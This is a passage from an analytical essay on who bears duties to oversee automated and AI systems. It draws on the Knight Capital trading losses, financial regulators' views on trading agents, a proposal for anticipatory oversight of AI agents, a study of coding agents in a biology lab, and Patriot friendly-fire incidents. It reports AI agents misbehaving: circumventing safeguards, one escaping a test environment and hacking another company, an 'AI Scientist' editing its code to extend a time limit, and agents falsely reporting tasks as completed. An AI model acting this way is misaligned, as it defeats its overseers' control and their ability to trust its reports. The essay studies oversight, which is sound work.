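Htin thinks the formula breaks down when an AI detects patterns that no human can see, because the burden of checking its output approaches infinity. But this shows only that checking each output is the wrong precaution to demand. A court could still ask whether the hospital should have tested the AI on patients with known diagnoses or limited its use. Htin proposes similar precautions. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can do, developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both would have to monitor for failures after release.

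Spending five minutes reviewing each of 1,200 rejections a day would take 100 hours, which would require 13 recruiters and cost 4,800 euros. On the same assumptions, the reviews would save applicants an expected 30,000 euros. The recruiter can't hire 12 colleagues, but her employer can. It can also use the system to reject fewer people.

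## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the duty to build the means of control

On the morning of August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage and trading firm, made over 4 million unwanted stock trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An employer can hire more recruiters to check an AI's rejections, but no number of extra staff could have checked Knight's orders.

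Knight used conventional trading software that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent. The case is useful because investigators documented its speed and cause in detail. Nobody could have judged the trades one by one, but Knight could have built limits beforehand that would have blocked most of them.

### The server that a technician missed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

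Knight's order router split customers' orders, called "parent" orders, into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was updating the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

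The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. On August 1, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

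Starting at 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, another Knight system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders set off millions of child orders in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

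Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which was a reasonable step given the evidence they had, but those servers then began running Power Peg too.

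The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. A rival, Getco, helped rescue the firm and later merged with it.

### One order and the whole stream

No employee had a duty to stop a particular child order, because nobody could have noticed and understood it in time. That reason doesn't apply to stopping the whole stream of orders. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $148 million a minute. If they accumulated evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept the total to about $740 million.

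So the staff may have been able to prevent most of the harm even after it began. But Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and without it a technician might well hesitate to switch off a router that carried at least 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares.

An automatic limit would have stopped the router without anyone needing the courage to shut it down. Knight had assigned the account a $2 million limit but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Growing at its average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A cap that low might have interrupted legitimate trading, but a $100 million cap would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a control, since some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss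 limits.

### The Market Access Rule

Knight also had a legal duty to install limits. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes. The controls must work before an order reaches the market. To explain why, the SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, it has already sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

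Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice that accounted for an estimated 38 per cent of daily US share trading. The SEC held that a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whoever sends the orders, so the rule requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the limits. The one exception is that a broker may assign some checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and better placed to carry them out. The party responsible for the trades therefore has the power to stop them, which people in a moral crumple zone lack.

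In the French terms, the rule requires controls that a careful broker would expect to work, not the prevention of every mistaken order. Knight was therefore in breach from July 14, 2011, according to the SEC, more than a year before the August 1 losses, and would have been in breach without them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Becoming able to do what a duty requires

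Someone who can't do A now may be able to do it later by first doing B. A person who speaks no French can hold a conversation in French in a few years by taking lessons now. This is an indirect ability, and it has two parts:

1. At an earlier time, the agent can do B.
2. If the agent does B, the agent can do A at a later time.

In July 2012 Knight had an indirect ability to stop the August orders, because it could install a limit that would stop them. A secondary duty is a duty to do one thing so that another becomes possible.

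Political philosophers have studied such duties because governments often plead inability. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, from soft ones, such as a lack of money or institutions. People can often loosen soft constraints over time. Gilabert calls duties to widen what is feasible "dynamic duties". For instance, a state that can't yet afford health care for all its citizens might have a duty to build the tax system that would pay for it.

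At Knight, the limits of human perception were in effect a hard constraint, since no training would enable a person to judge 1,500 trades a second. The missing software was a soft constraint, so the duty to widen what was feasible required changing the router. Telling staff to watch it more closely would not have fulfilled that duty.

It is unclear where a secondary duty to build the means of control comes from. If Knight had a duty to stop mistaken orders only once it was able to, a firm that never builds a limit never acquires that duty. Such a firm seems to have no reason to build the limit, and could avoid the duty by remaining unable to fulfill it.

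One solution is to count indirect ability as ability. Like Vranas's traveller, who must catch a flight to keep an evening appointment, Knight could have had a duty in July to prevent mistaken orders in August, which it could do by building a limit. The other solution is a conditional duty not to send orders at machine speed unless the firm can stop them. A firm can fulfil this duty by building a limit or by staying out of the market. The conditional duty covers more cases because it also applies to a firm that cannot build the limit.

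Either solution makes Knight's helplessness after 9:30 a breach of an earlier duty, much like Adams's helplessness at the cinema. But Adams gave up an ability, while Knight never acquired the one it needed. Failing to acquire an ability is often innocent. A passer-by who never learned to swim has usually done nothing wrong when someone drowns, but a lifeguard who never learned has, because the job requires swimming. Knight is like the lifeguard, because it took on a business that requires the power to stop its own orders.

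### When each duty began and lapsed

The timeline below applies these ideas to Knight. The 2005 entry concerns only a moral duty, because the Market Access Rule did not yet exist.

| Time | Duty that begins | Duty that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Test Power Peg or delete it, after moving its counter | |
| July 14, 2011 | Maintain automatic limits on orders, as the law now requires | |
| October 2011 | Look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, after a costly error in another system | |
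| July 27, 2012 | Check that every server receives the new code | |
| August 1, 8:01 am | Investigate the "Power Peg disabled" emails | |
| 9:30 am | Stop the stream of orders as soon as someone can recognise it as faulty | Prevent the first unwanted trades |
| About 10:15 am | Report what happened, limit the losses and repair the system | Prevent that morning's unwanted trades |

In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks was still using data from a weekend test to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. After that loss, it was harder for the firm to say that it could not have foreseen the danger.

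The duty to investigate the emails is the least certain one listed. Staff had 89 minutes and a message that named a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. But an employer that sends staff a stream of messages they have learned to ignore can't fairly expect them to recognise the one that matters. Knight's clearer failure was not making anyone responsible for reading the messages.

As with Adams, Knight's earlier breaches remained after its duty to prevent the trades had lapsed. Its duty to have limits did not lapse, because it would need them for the next day's trading.

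### How much the duty can cost

The SEC estimated that a broker would need about three months and $270,000 to build a system of controls from scratch, or two weeks and $40,000 to upgrade an existing one. Brokers who commented on the proposal thought these estimates were far too low, and one put the cost at more than $2 million a year.

Even the higher figure looks modest beside what Knight lost. By the Learned Hand formula, spending $2 million a year to avoid a loss of $460 million is worthwhile if the annual chance of the loss exceeds

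2 ÷ 460 ≈ 0.43 per cent,

or about once in 230 years. This assumes that the controls would prevent the whole loss. It also counts money that was mostly Knight's own, and a firm may usually gamble with its own money. A duty to other people has to rest on the harm to them, such as the distorted prices and the danger that the sudden failure of a large broker poses to everyone who trades through it. That harm is harder to price.

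Knight could also have protected itself much more cheaply. Suppose a technician copies code to a server correctly 99 times in 100, and each copy is independent of the others. The chance of at least one mistake across eight servers is

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 7.7 per cent.

A firm that updates its router every month should then expect about one faulty update a year. If a second technician catches nine out of ten faulty updates, the chance that any given update goes live with a fault falls below 1 per cent. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the August 1 events. Knight therefore cannot use cost as a defence, and most of the blame should not fall on the technician's mistake.

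A small firm that can't afford $2 million a year for controls is a harder case, but it can still stop trading at machine speed. The SEC accepted that its rule might curb some smaller firms' algorithmic trading, and that slower orders and reduced trading might raise costs for others. Losing a line of business is a serious loss, but it does not seem unfair when the alternative is to expose other people to a danger the firm can't contain. The duty would be too demanding if the controls cost everyone more than the harm they prevent.

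### The ability to build

A duty to build a control also requires the ability to build it. If nobody can build the control, nobody has a duty to do so, but the question remains whether anyone may deploy the system. If nobody knows whether the control can be built, a firm that wants to deploy the system can at least have a duty to find out.

A secondary duty to build the means of control seems to threaten a regress. Knight needed a limit to stop the orders and engineers to build the limit, and it would have needed a budget to hire engineers. The chain ends at the first step that someone can take now. If there is no such step, there is no secondary duty. Knight's chain was short because the firm already employed people who had built automatic shutdowns.

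The more steps a control depends on, the less likely it is to be completed. If it requires winning approval, hiring, building, testing and maintenance, and each step has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. These odds are a reason to keep the system disconnected until the last step is finished, not a reason to skip the first. A firm that connects the system at the start is relying on a control it may never have.

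### An overseer without a budget

The employee who watched Knight's monitoring tool could presumably not have ordered new software. An overseer in this position has a smaller secondary duty to report that the screen shows no limits and sounds no alarm, to ask for permission to disconnect the router, and to refuse to confirm that the arrangement works. If managers ignore the report, the duty to build the control remains with the people who can fund it and does not pass to the overseer.

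The Market Access Rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the broker's controls comply with it. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He did not notice the error and believed that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed statements for him with a similar error.

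His belief excuses him only in part. He knew that staff were still completing the description of the firm's controls, and the reviews behind the certificate had never covered the possibility that the router might malfunction. He could have asked before anything went wrong, just as Smith's doctor could have read the journal. A duty to certify is useful because it gives someone with authority an occasion to find out what the overseers lack.

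### AI agents that trade

Financial regulators have begun to ask whether such rules are enough for AI agents. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, discussed the risks of agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents acting without human approval as a risk and warns that agents may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms were exploring agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders.

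Few firms seem to have gone that far. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards, found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents to help keep people in their jobs for a while. Small investors may adopt autonomous trading sooner. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) describes American lawmakers questioning the SEC about investor protection after the broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools.

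In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called it a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". In its final guidance, published in October, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) adds that the FSB dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

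Triggers solve the problem of speed if the agent has to wait for an answer, but they don't solve the problem of volume. If an agent places 10,000 orders a day and 1 per cent of them need approval, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each will need five hours a day. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents suggests that such a reviewer would soon start approving orders without reading them. A firm therefore has to set triggers that rarely fire and use automatic limits for everything else.

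Those limits can be the kind Knight lacked. A cap on a firm's total position works whether the order comes from a fixed rule or a language model, and the Market Access Rule makes the broker responsible in both cases. With an agent, the broker has another reason to keep exclusive control of the cap, because some agents have circumvented safeguards. Reuters mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company. A cap doesn't prevent bad decisions that stay within it.

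One broker's cap also can't prevent a crash that many brokers cause together. If 100 firms each allow their agents to sell $50 million of shares, and the agents all react to the same news, they can sell $5 billion without any firm breaching its limit. Breeden said that the Bank of England was experimenting with simulations to learn which features of agents cause this kind of herding, and suggested that markets might need a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere. No broker has the authority to build one, so the secondary duty to build it would fall on exchanges and regulators.

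## A proposal to oversee agents before they act

A firm can cap the position a trading agent builds up, but many other harms have no obvious cap. An agent that answers someone's email may do nothing dangerous in any single message and still neglect the people who most need a reply. In September 2026 Baum and colleagues proposed anticipatory oversight, in which the person who deploys such an agent, whom they call the principal, oversees it largely in advance. The principal writes down what the agent should aim for, what it may do and when it must ask, then revises these instructions based on what the agent did.

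### A secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour

Their example is an AI secretary for the leader of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Suppose it handles 40 items an hour, or 320 in an eight-hour day. If each one took her a minute to approve, she would need five hours and twenty minutes a day. Even without approval fatigue, she might as well write many of the replies herself.

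Reviewing totals at the end of the week takes less time but can reveal problems too late. The secretary may have a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them. Suppose it declines 12 of 15 requests from students and 9 of 45 from everyone else. The overall rate of 35 per cent may look normal, and a breakdown by sender would reveal the problem only after the 12 refusals. The secretary might also forward a confidential, unpublished manuscript to six people, each with a plausible reason to see it, and she would notice only after the draft had circulated widely.

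### Specification, operation and inspection

Under the proposal, the researcher begins by writing a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the secretary, it might include:

- purposes, such as answering routine messages within a day;
- limits, such as never sending unpublished work outside the group;
- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as her commitment to mentoring students;
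- triggers for asking her, such as an unfamiliar kind of request or several refusals to the same person.

She doesn't have to invent all of this, because much of it comes from her roles as a supervisor, a colleague and a member of a university with confidentiality rules.

The secretary then works on its own. Its training should make it responsive to the agenda, and restrictions inside and outside its software should block what the agenda forbids. Afterwards the researcher compares its records with the agenda. If she finds it has turned away mostly students, she may realise she expected it to protect their time but never wrote this down. She then adds the instruction, and the cycle repeats.

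Managers have long delegated in a similar way, by setting goals and judging results. But a human secretary picks up unwritten norms from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether the secretary understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think neither works reliably with an AI agent, so the principal has to spell out more of these norms. The software must let her express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, read what the agent did, and change the agenda without retraining the whole system.

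### Meaningful human control

The proposal builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many people agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force, but the term had no precise meaning. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

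Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. A system can fail this condition while giving correct results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but responded to snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

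Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. For example, nobody meets both requirements if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

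The condition also applies before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check before a flight whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to. If he skips this check and the systems later prevent him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

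Baum and colleagues apply tracking to distal reasons, which are a person's longer-term plans, values and commitments. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to respond to its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the secretary responds to the full calendar but not to the researcher's commitment to her students. The agenda is supposed to put that commitment in a form the agent can respond to. Tracing then leads back to the researcher, who sets the agenda, inspects the results and knows she may have to answer for them.

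Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. If the researcher told the secretary to ignore students, it could be under meaningful human control while doing so.

### Writing the rules as the duty itself

Baum and colleagues go further and argue that anticipatory oversight is itself the fulfilment of the principal's prospective duty.

1. The principal's roles give her a prospective duty to guard against harms that her activities may cause other people.
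2. The agenda expresses what the principal's roles require of her.
3. When the activity is deploying an agent, guarding against those harms consists in setting, monitoring and revising the agenda.
4. Therefore a principal who genuinely does this fulfils her prospective duty.

The third premise matters most because it replaces a duty to stop every bad message with a duty to keep the instructions adequate, which in the French terms is an obligation of means. Someone with enough time and suitable software can fulfil this duty, so it fits the principle that "ought" implies "can" much better. The provider and the researcher's employer still have their own duties.

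But she still has to react when one of the agenda's triggers calls her back while the agent is working, and speed then matters again. She can decide whether a manuscript should go out if the secretary asks first and waits for her reply, but if it gives her only ten seconds to object, she may be in a meeting and miss the request. A duty that relies on triggers is therefore fair only if the agent stops until she answers or gives her enough time that she can realistically respond.

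### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Suppose the researcher wrote a careful agenda and inspected the records diligently, but the secretary leaked a collaborator's draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that the researcher is still answerable, meaning that the collaborator may demand an account and she owes one. Maximilian Kiener, one of the four authors, had developed this idea in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), where he discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver blamelessly hits and kills a child.

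According to Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. The lorry driver meets both requirements. He may answer simply that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. But he would disrespect the parents if he told them that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

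The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. On his view, answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against one's conduct, and a driver who could not have foreseen the accident had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, because he could take precautions against accidents in general. This seems to make it reasonable to ask the driver about his brakes and speed. It is less clear that the earlier opportunity makes him responsible for the death, since he used it as well as anyone could have.

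### Who has to answer, and for what

Baum and colleagues argue that requiring a researcher to answer even when she did everything her role required does not bring back the unfairness that the proposal was meant to remove, because answering is not the same as accepting blame. She can justify the agenda, or concede that it fell short and offer an excuse, for example that she could not reasonably have known about the gap. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. Under strict liability in law, by contrast, proof that she took care would make no difference.

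This reply is persuasive as long as the researcher can give the answer. Baum and colleagues say that a student keeps the right to an answer even if the researcher can't reconstruct how the agent weighed the request. But the researcher can't have a duty to explain what she has no way of finding out. She can describe her own precautions, admit what she doesn't know and apologise, which on Kiener's account can be enough. A student who wants to know why the agent refused may need an answer from the provider.

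The proposal also divides failures by where they arise. The examples here apply that division to the secretary.

| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The researcher never wrote that students take priority | The researcher |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software could not represent the exceptions | The provider |
| Compliance | The software stored the instruction, but the agent did not follow it | The provider |
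| Inspection | The records showed the pattern, but nobody read them | The researcher, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, but he concedes that this is also a problem. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to an accident. Making all of them answer would be impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with the most responsibility first, but philosophers disagree about how to measure a person's contribution. The people affected will probably turn to the principal, because she is the easiest to find. If hers is the only answer they hear, she may become a moral crumple zone even though nobody set out to blame her.

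The case for holding an overseer answerable is also weaker if she never had a chance to take precautions. The imagined employee at PocketOS watched a log but did not choose the agent, write its instructions or give it access to the database. That employee arguably contributed nothing to the deletion and so does not meet Kiener's requirements. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and funders may dictate part of an agenda. It would be fair to ask a principal about the parts she could change and her employer about the rest.

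### Foreseeing enough to write the agenda

Nobody can list every situation an agent will meet. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal doesn't need a complete list. She writes down what she can, tests the draft on simulated cases and improves it after each round of inspection.

Learning from experience works well when early mistakes are small and reversible. The researcher can offer a neglected student another meeting, but she can't take back a manuscript that six people have read. By inspecting its agent's records after losing its database, PocketOS would have learned little that it couldn't have learned earlier with less harm. A first agenda should therefore block irreversible actions or make the agent wait for approval, and allow trial and error for everything else.

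Inspection requires foresight too. The secretary handles 1,600 items in a five-day week. If six of them are forwarded manuscripts and the researcher reads 50 items at random, she has about a 17 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. A search for attachments would find them all, but she would have to think of doing it. The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not.

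### Agendas that nobody uses

A busy principal could copy an agenda from a template, glance at a summary every Friday and sign it. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and say it does not fulfil the duty, because only genuine inspection and revision count. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help an outsider tell genuine oversight from pretence. Baum and colleagues add that pretence is easier to detect, though still not prevented, if the agenda gives reasons, if inspection covers patterns as well as single actions, and if the principal must answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

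*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that records are better judged by whether they are accurate, current and useful enough for a competent person to decide when to permit, halt or reverse an agent's action. To test tracking, the researcher could change one instruction, run last week's messages through a copy of the secretary that can't send anything, and see whether its decisions change. If they stay the same where they should differ, the agenda isn't guiding them. Planted errors could show whether her inspection, or a recruiter's review, catches mistakes.

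### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) offer evidence about how hard this work is. They draw on fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who were testing how well coding agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Its results fell within the accepted range, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. But the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, reviewed its steps and found that it had used one fly to represent all of them. He called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

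This is a failure of tracking. Suppose five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, which is also the third fly's speed. If the slowest fly had moved at 9 instead of 4, the average would have been 11, but an agent that looked only at the third fly would still have reported 10. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) also applies tracing to science, and requires that people can understand a tool's behaviour by the standards of their discipline. Ryo could understand the agent's behaviour in this way only because he audited its method as well as its answer.

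Such audits take time. In a separate study that Passi and Singh describe, a system of five agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Another task was to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air, and Ryo monitored this work with a simple graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one leg's line on the graph should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong with the data. But the graph can't reveal every error. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible. The team checked results after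 the agents had run rather than watching them continuously, so the example shows what a useful warning sign looks like but not whether a person would have noticed it in time to intervene.

The team's debate about steering, or guiding an agent before it starts, is most relevant to anticipatory oversight. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor also worried that detailed prompts could "smuggle a solution" into a test. That worry matters less outside testing, but ordinary users have a related problem. If they say too little, the agent may misunderstand the task, and if they have to spell out everything, they lose much of the benefit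 of delegating. Passi and Singh add that nobody can anticipate every failure.

An agent may not follow even a clear instruction. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments ran past the team's time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Under the proposal, this is a compliance failure, and the remedy is to enforce the limit where the agent can't change it.

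The fieldwork covers a few episodes in one laboratory, so it can't show how often such failures occur. But the scientists were experts, knew roughly what the answers should be and were looking for mistakes. Most people who supervise agents have fewer of these advantages.

### Duties for builders and deployers

Passi and Singh conclude that users should not be responsible for supervising systems that nobody designed for supervision. They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it, to explain what each control does, and to choose information that suits the task and the user's expertise. Before adopting an agent, deployers should obtain access to incident records and a right to independent review. They should also decide who may stop the agent, revoke its passwords or order a new run, and give those people time and training.

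Baum and colleagues agree that providers must supply systems that people can oversee, and that organisations must give principals enough time. They would delay deploying a high-risk agent that can't meet their requirements. But they treat this support largely as a precondition of their account, whereas Passi and Singh focus their recommendations on it. The laboratory case gives some reason to prefer Passi and Singh's emphasis, because Ryo's skill would have been of little use without records of what the agent had done.

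Moving duties to deployers helps less when the deployer is one person. A hospital can refuse to buy an agent unless the provider grants it audit rights. A researcher who subscribes to an AI secretary can't negotiate such terms, so she depends on the provider to offer usable records to every customer, or on the law to require providers to do so.

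## Patriot missiles, autonomous weapons and the duty not to deploy

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three men on board. Patriot is an air defence system whose computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as aircraft or missiles. People decided on both launches, believing they were firing at missiles. Baum and colleagues would delay deploying a high-risk agent that nobody can oversee. Weapons are a hard test of that idea because people can die from delayed deployment as well as from errors.

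### One minute to decide

The first aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado, was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

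The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British report calls the battery "autonomous" in the sense that it was working without its normal communications links, not that it chose its own targets.

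The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the British board of inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. So they could have saved the aircraft, but they had little reason to wait. If the symbol had been right, a delay might have killed them, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. Firing probably looked like the best option on the evidence they had, even though holding fire was in fact better. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

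On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his ship in an F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery reported his aircraft to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre labelled it as one. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

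A second report is much weaker evidence if both observers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each battery misclassifies a jet as a missile once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same jet once in a million cases. If the same feature of the jet's flight path causes both to misclassify it, the second report adds almost nothing. The published summary did not explain why the operators were fooled, but two batteries of the same type were watching the same aircraft, so the command centre had reason to doubt that their errors were independent.

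### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. But the board also found that the system was poorly suited to the conditions. Its operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

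Patriot crews shot down about one in 20,500 of those flights, but two of the 11 targets they engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, only two of 902 targets would have been friendly, or 0.2 per cent. How far a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on how many real missiles they can expect, as well as on how good the software is.

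The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the main IFF mode, which had already performed badly in many training exercises, and suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British board asked for more research into IFF failures and closer coordination of airspace use. The commander who reviewed its findings added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that every type of IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning.

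The crew that shot down the Tornado controlled the launch, so it had causal power, one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It lacked another, epistemic access, so more control would not have been enough. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". But the Army had taught crews to trust the system, so it bears much of the responsibility for that trust. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as evidence that military accidents can originate in the way armed forces buy and develop software. The crew and the command centre had the last chance to hold fire, but the people who had seen IFF fail in exercises had known about the danger for much longer.

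### From inability to restraint

An overseer's inability to prevent an error can release the overseer from the duty to prevent it. It can also be a reason for someone else not to use the system:

1. Deploying a weapon is permissible only if someone can prevent its grave errors.
2. Nobody can prevent this weapon's grave errors.
3. Whoever would deploy it can refrain.
4. Therefore that person ought to refrain.

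The first two premises are enough to make deployment wrong. The third is included because a duty to refrain must also satisfy the principle that "ought" implies "can". It almost always does, because a commander who can switch a battery on can also leave it off, barring a compulsion like that of Graham's surgeon. Soldiers may die as a result, but the commander is still able to leave it off. The principle therefore excuses an operator who had no way of recognising a friendly aircraft, but not whoever put the operator in that position.

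However, the commander may also have a duty to protect the troops, which may be impossible while the battery is off. If "ought" implies "can", the commander can't have both duties, just as the lifeguard in Kurthy and colleagues' story has no duty to save both swimmers. The principle alone doesn't determine which duty the commander has, because that depends on whether the first premise is true.

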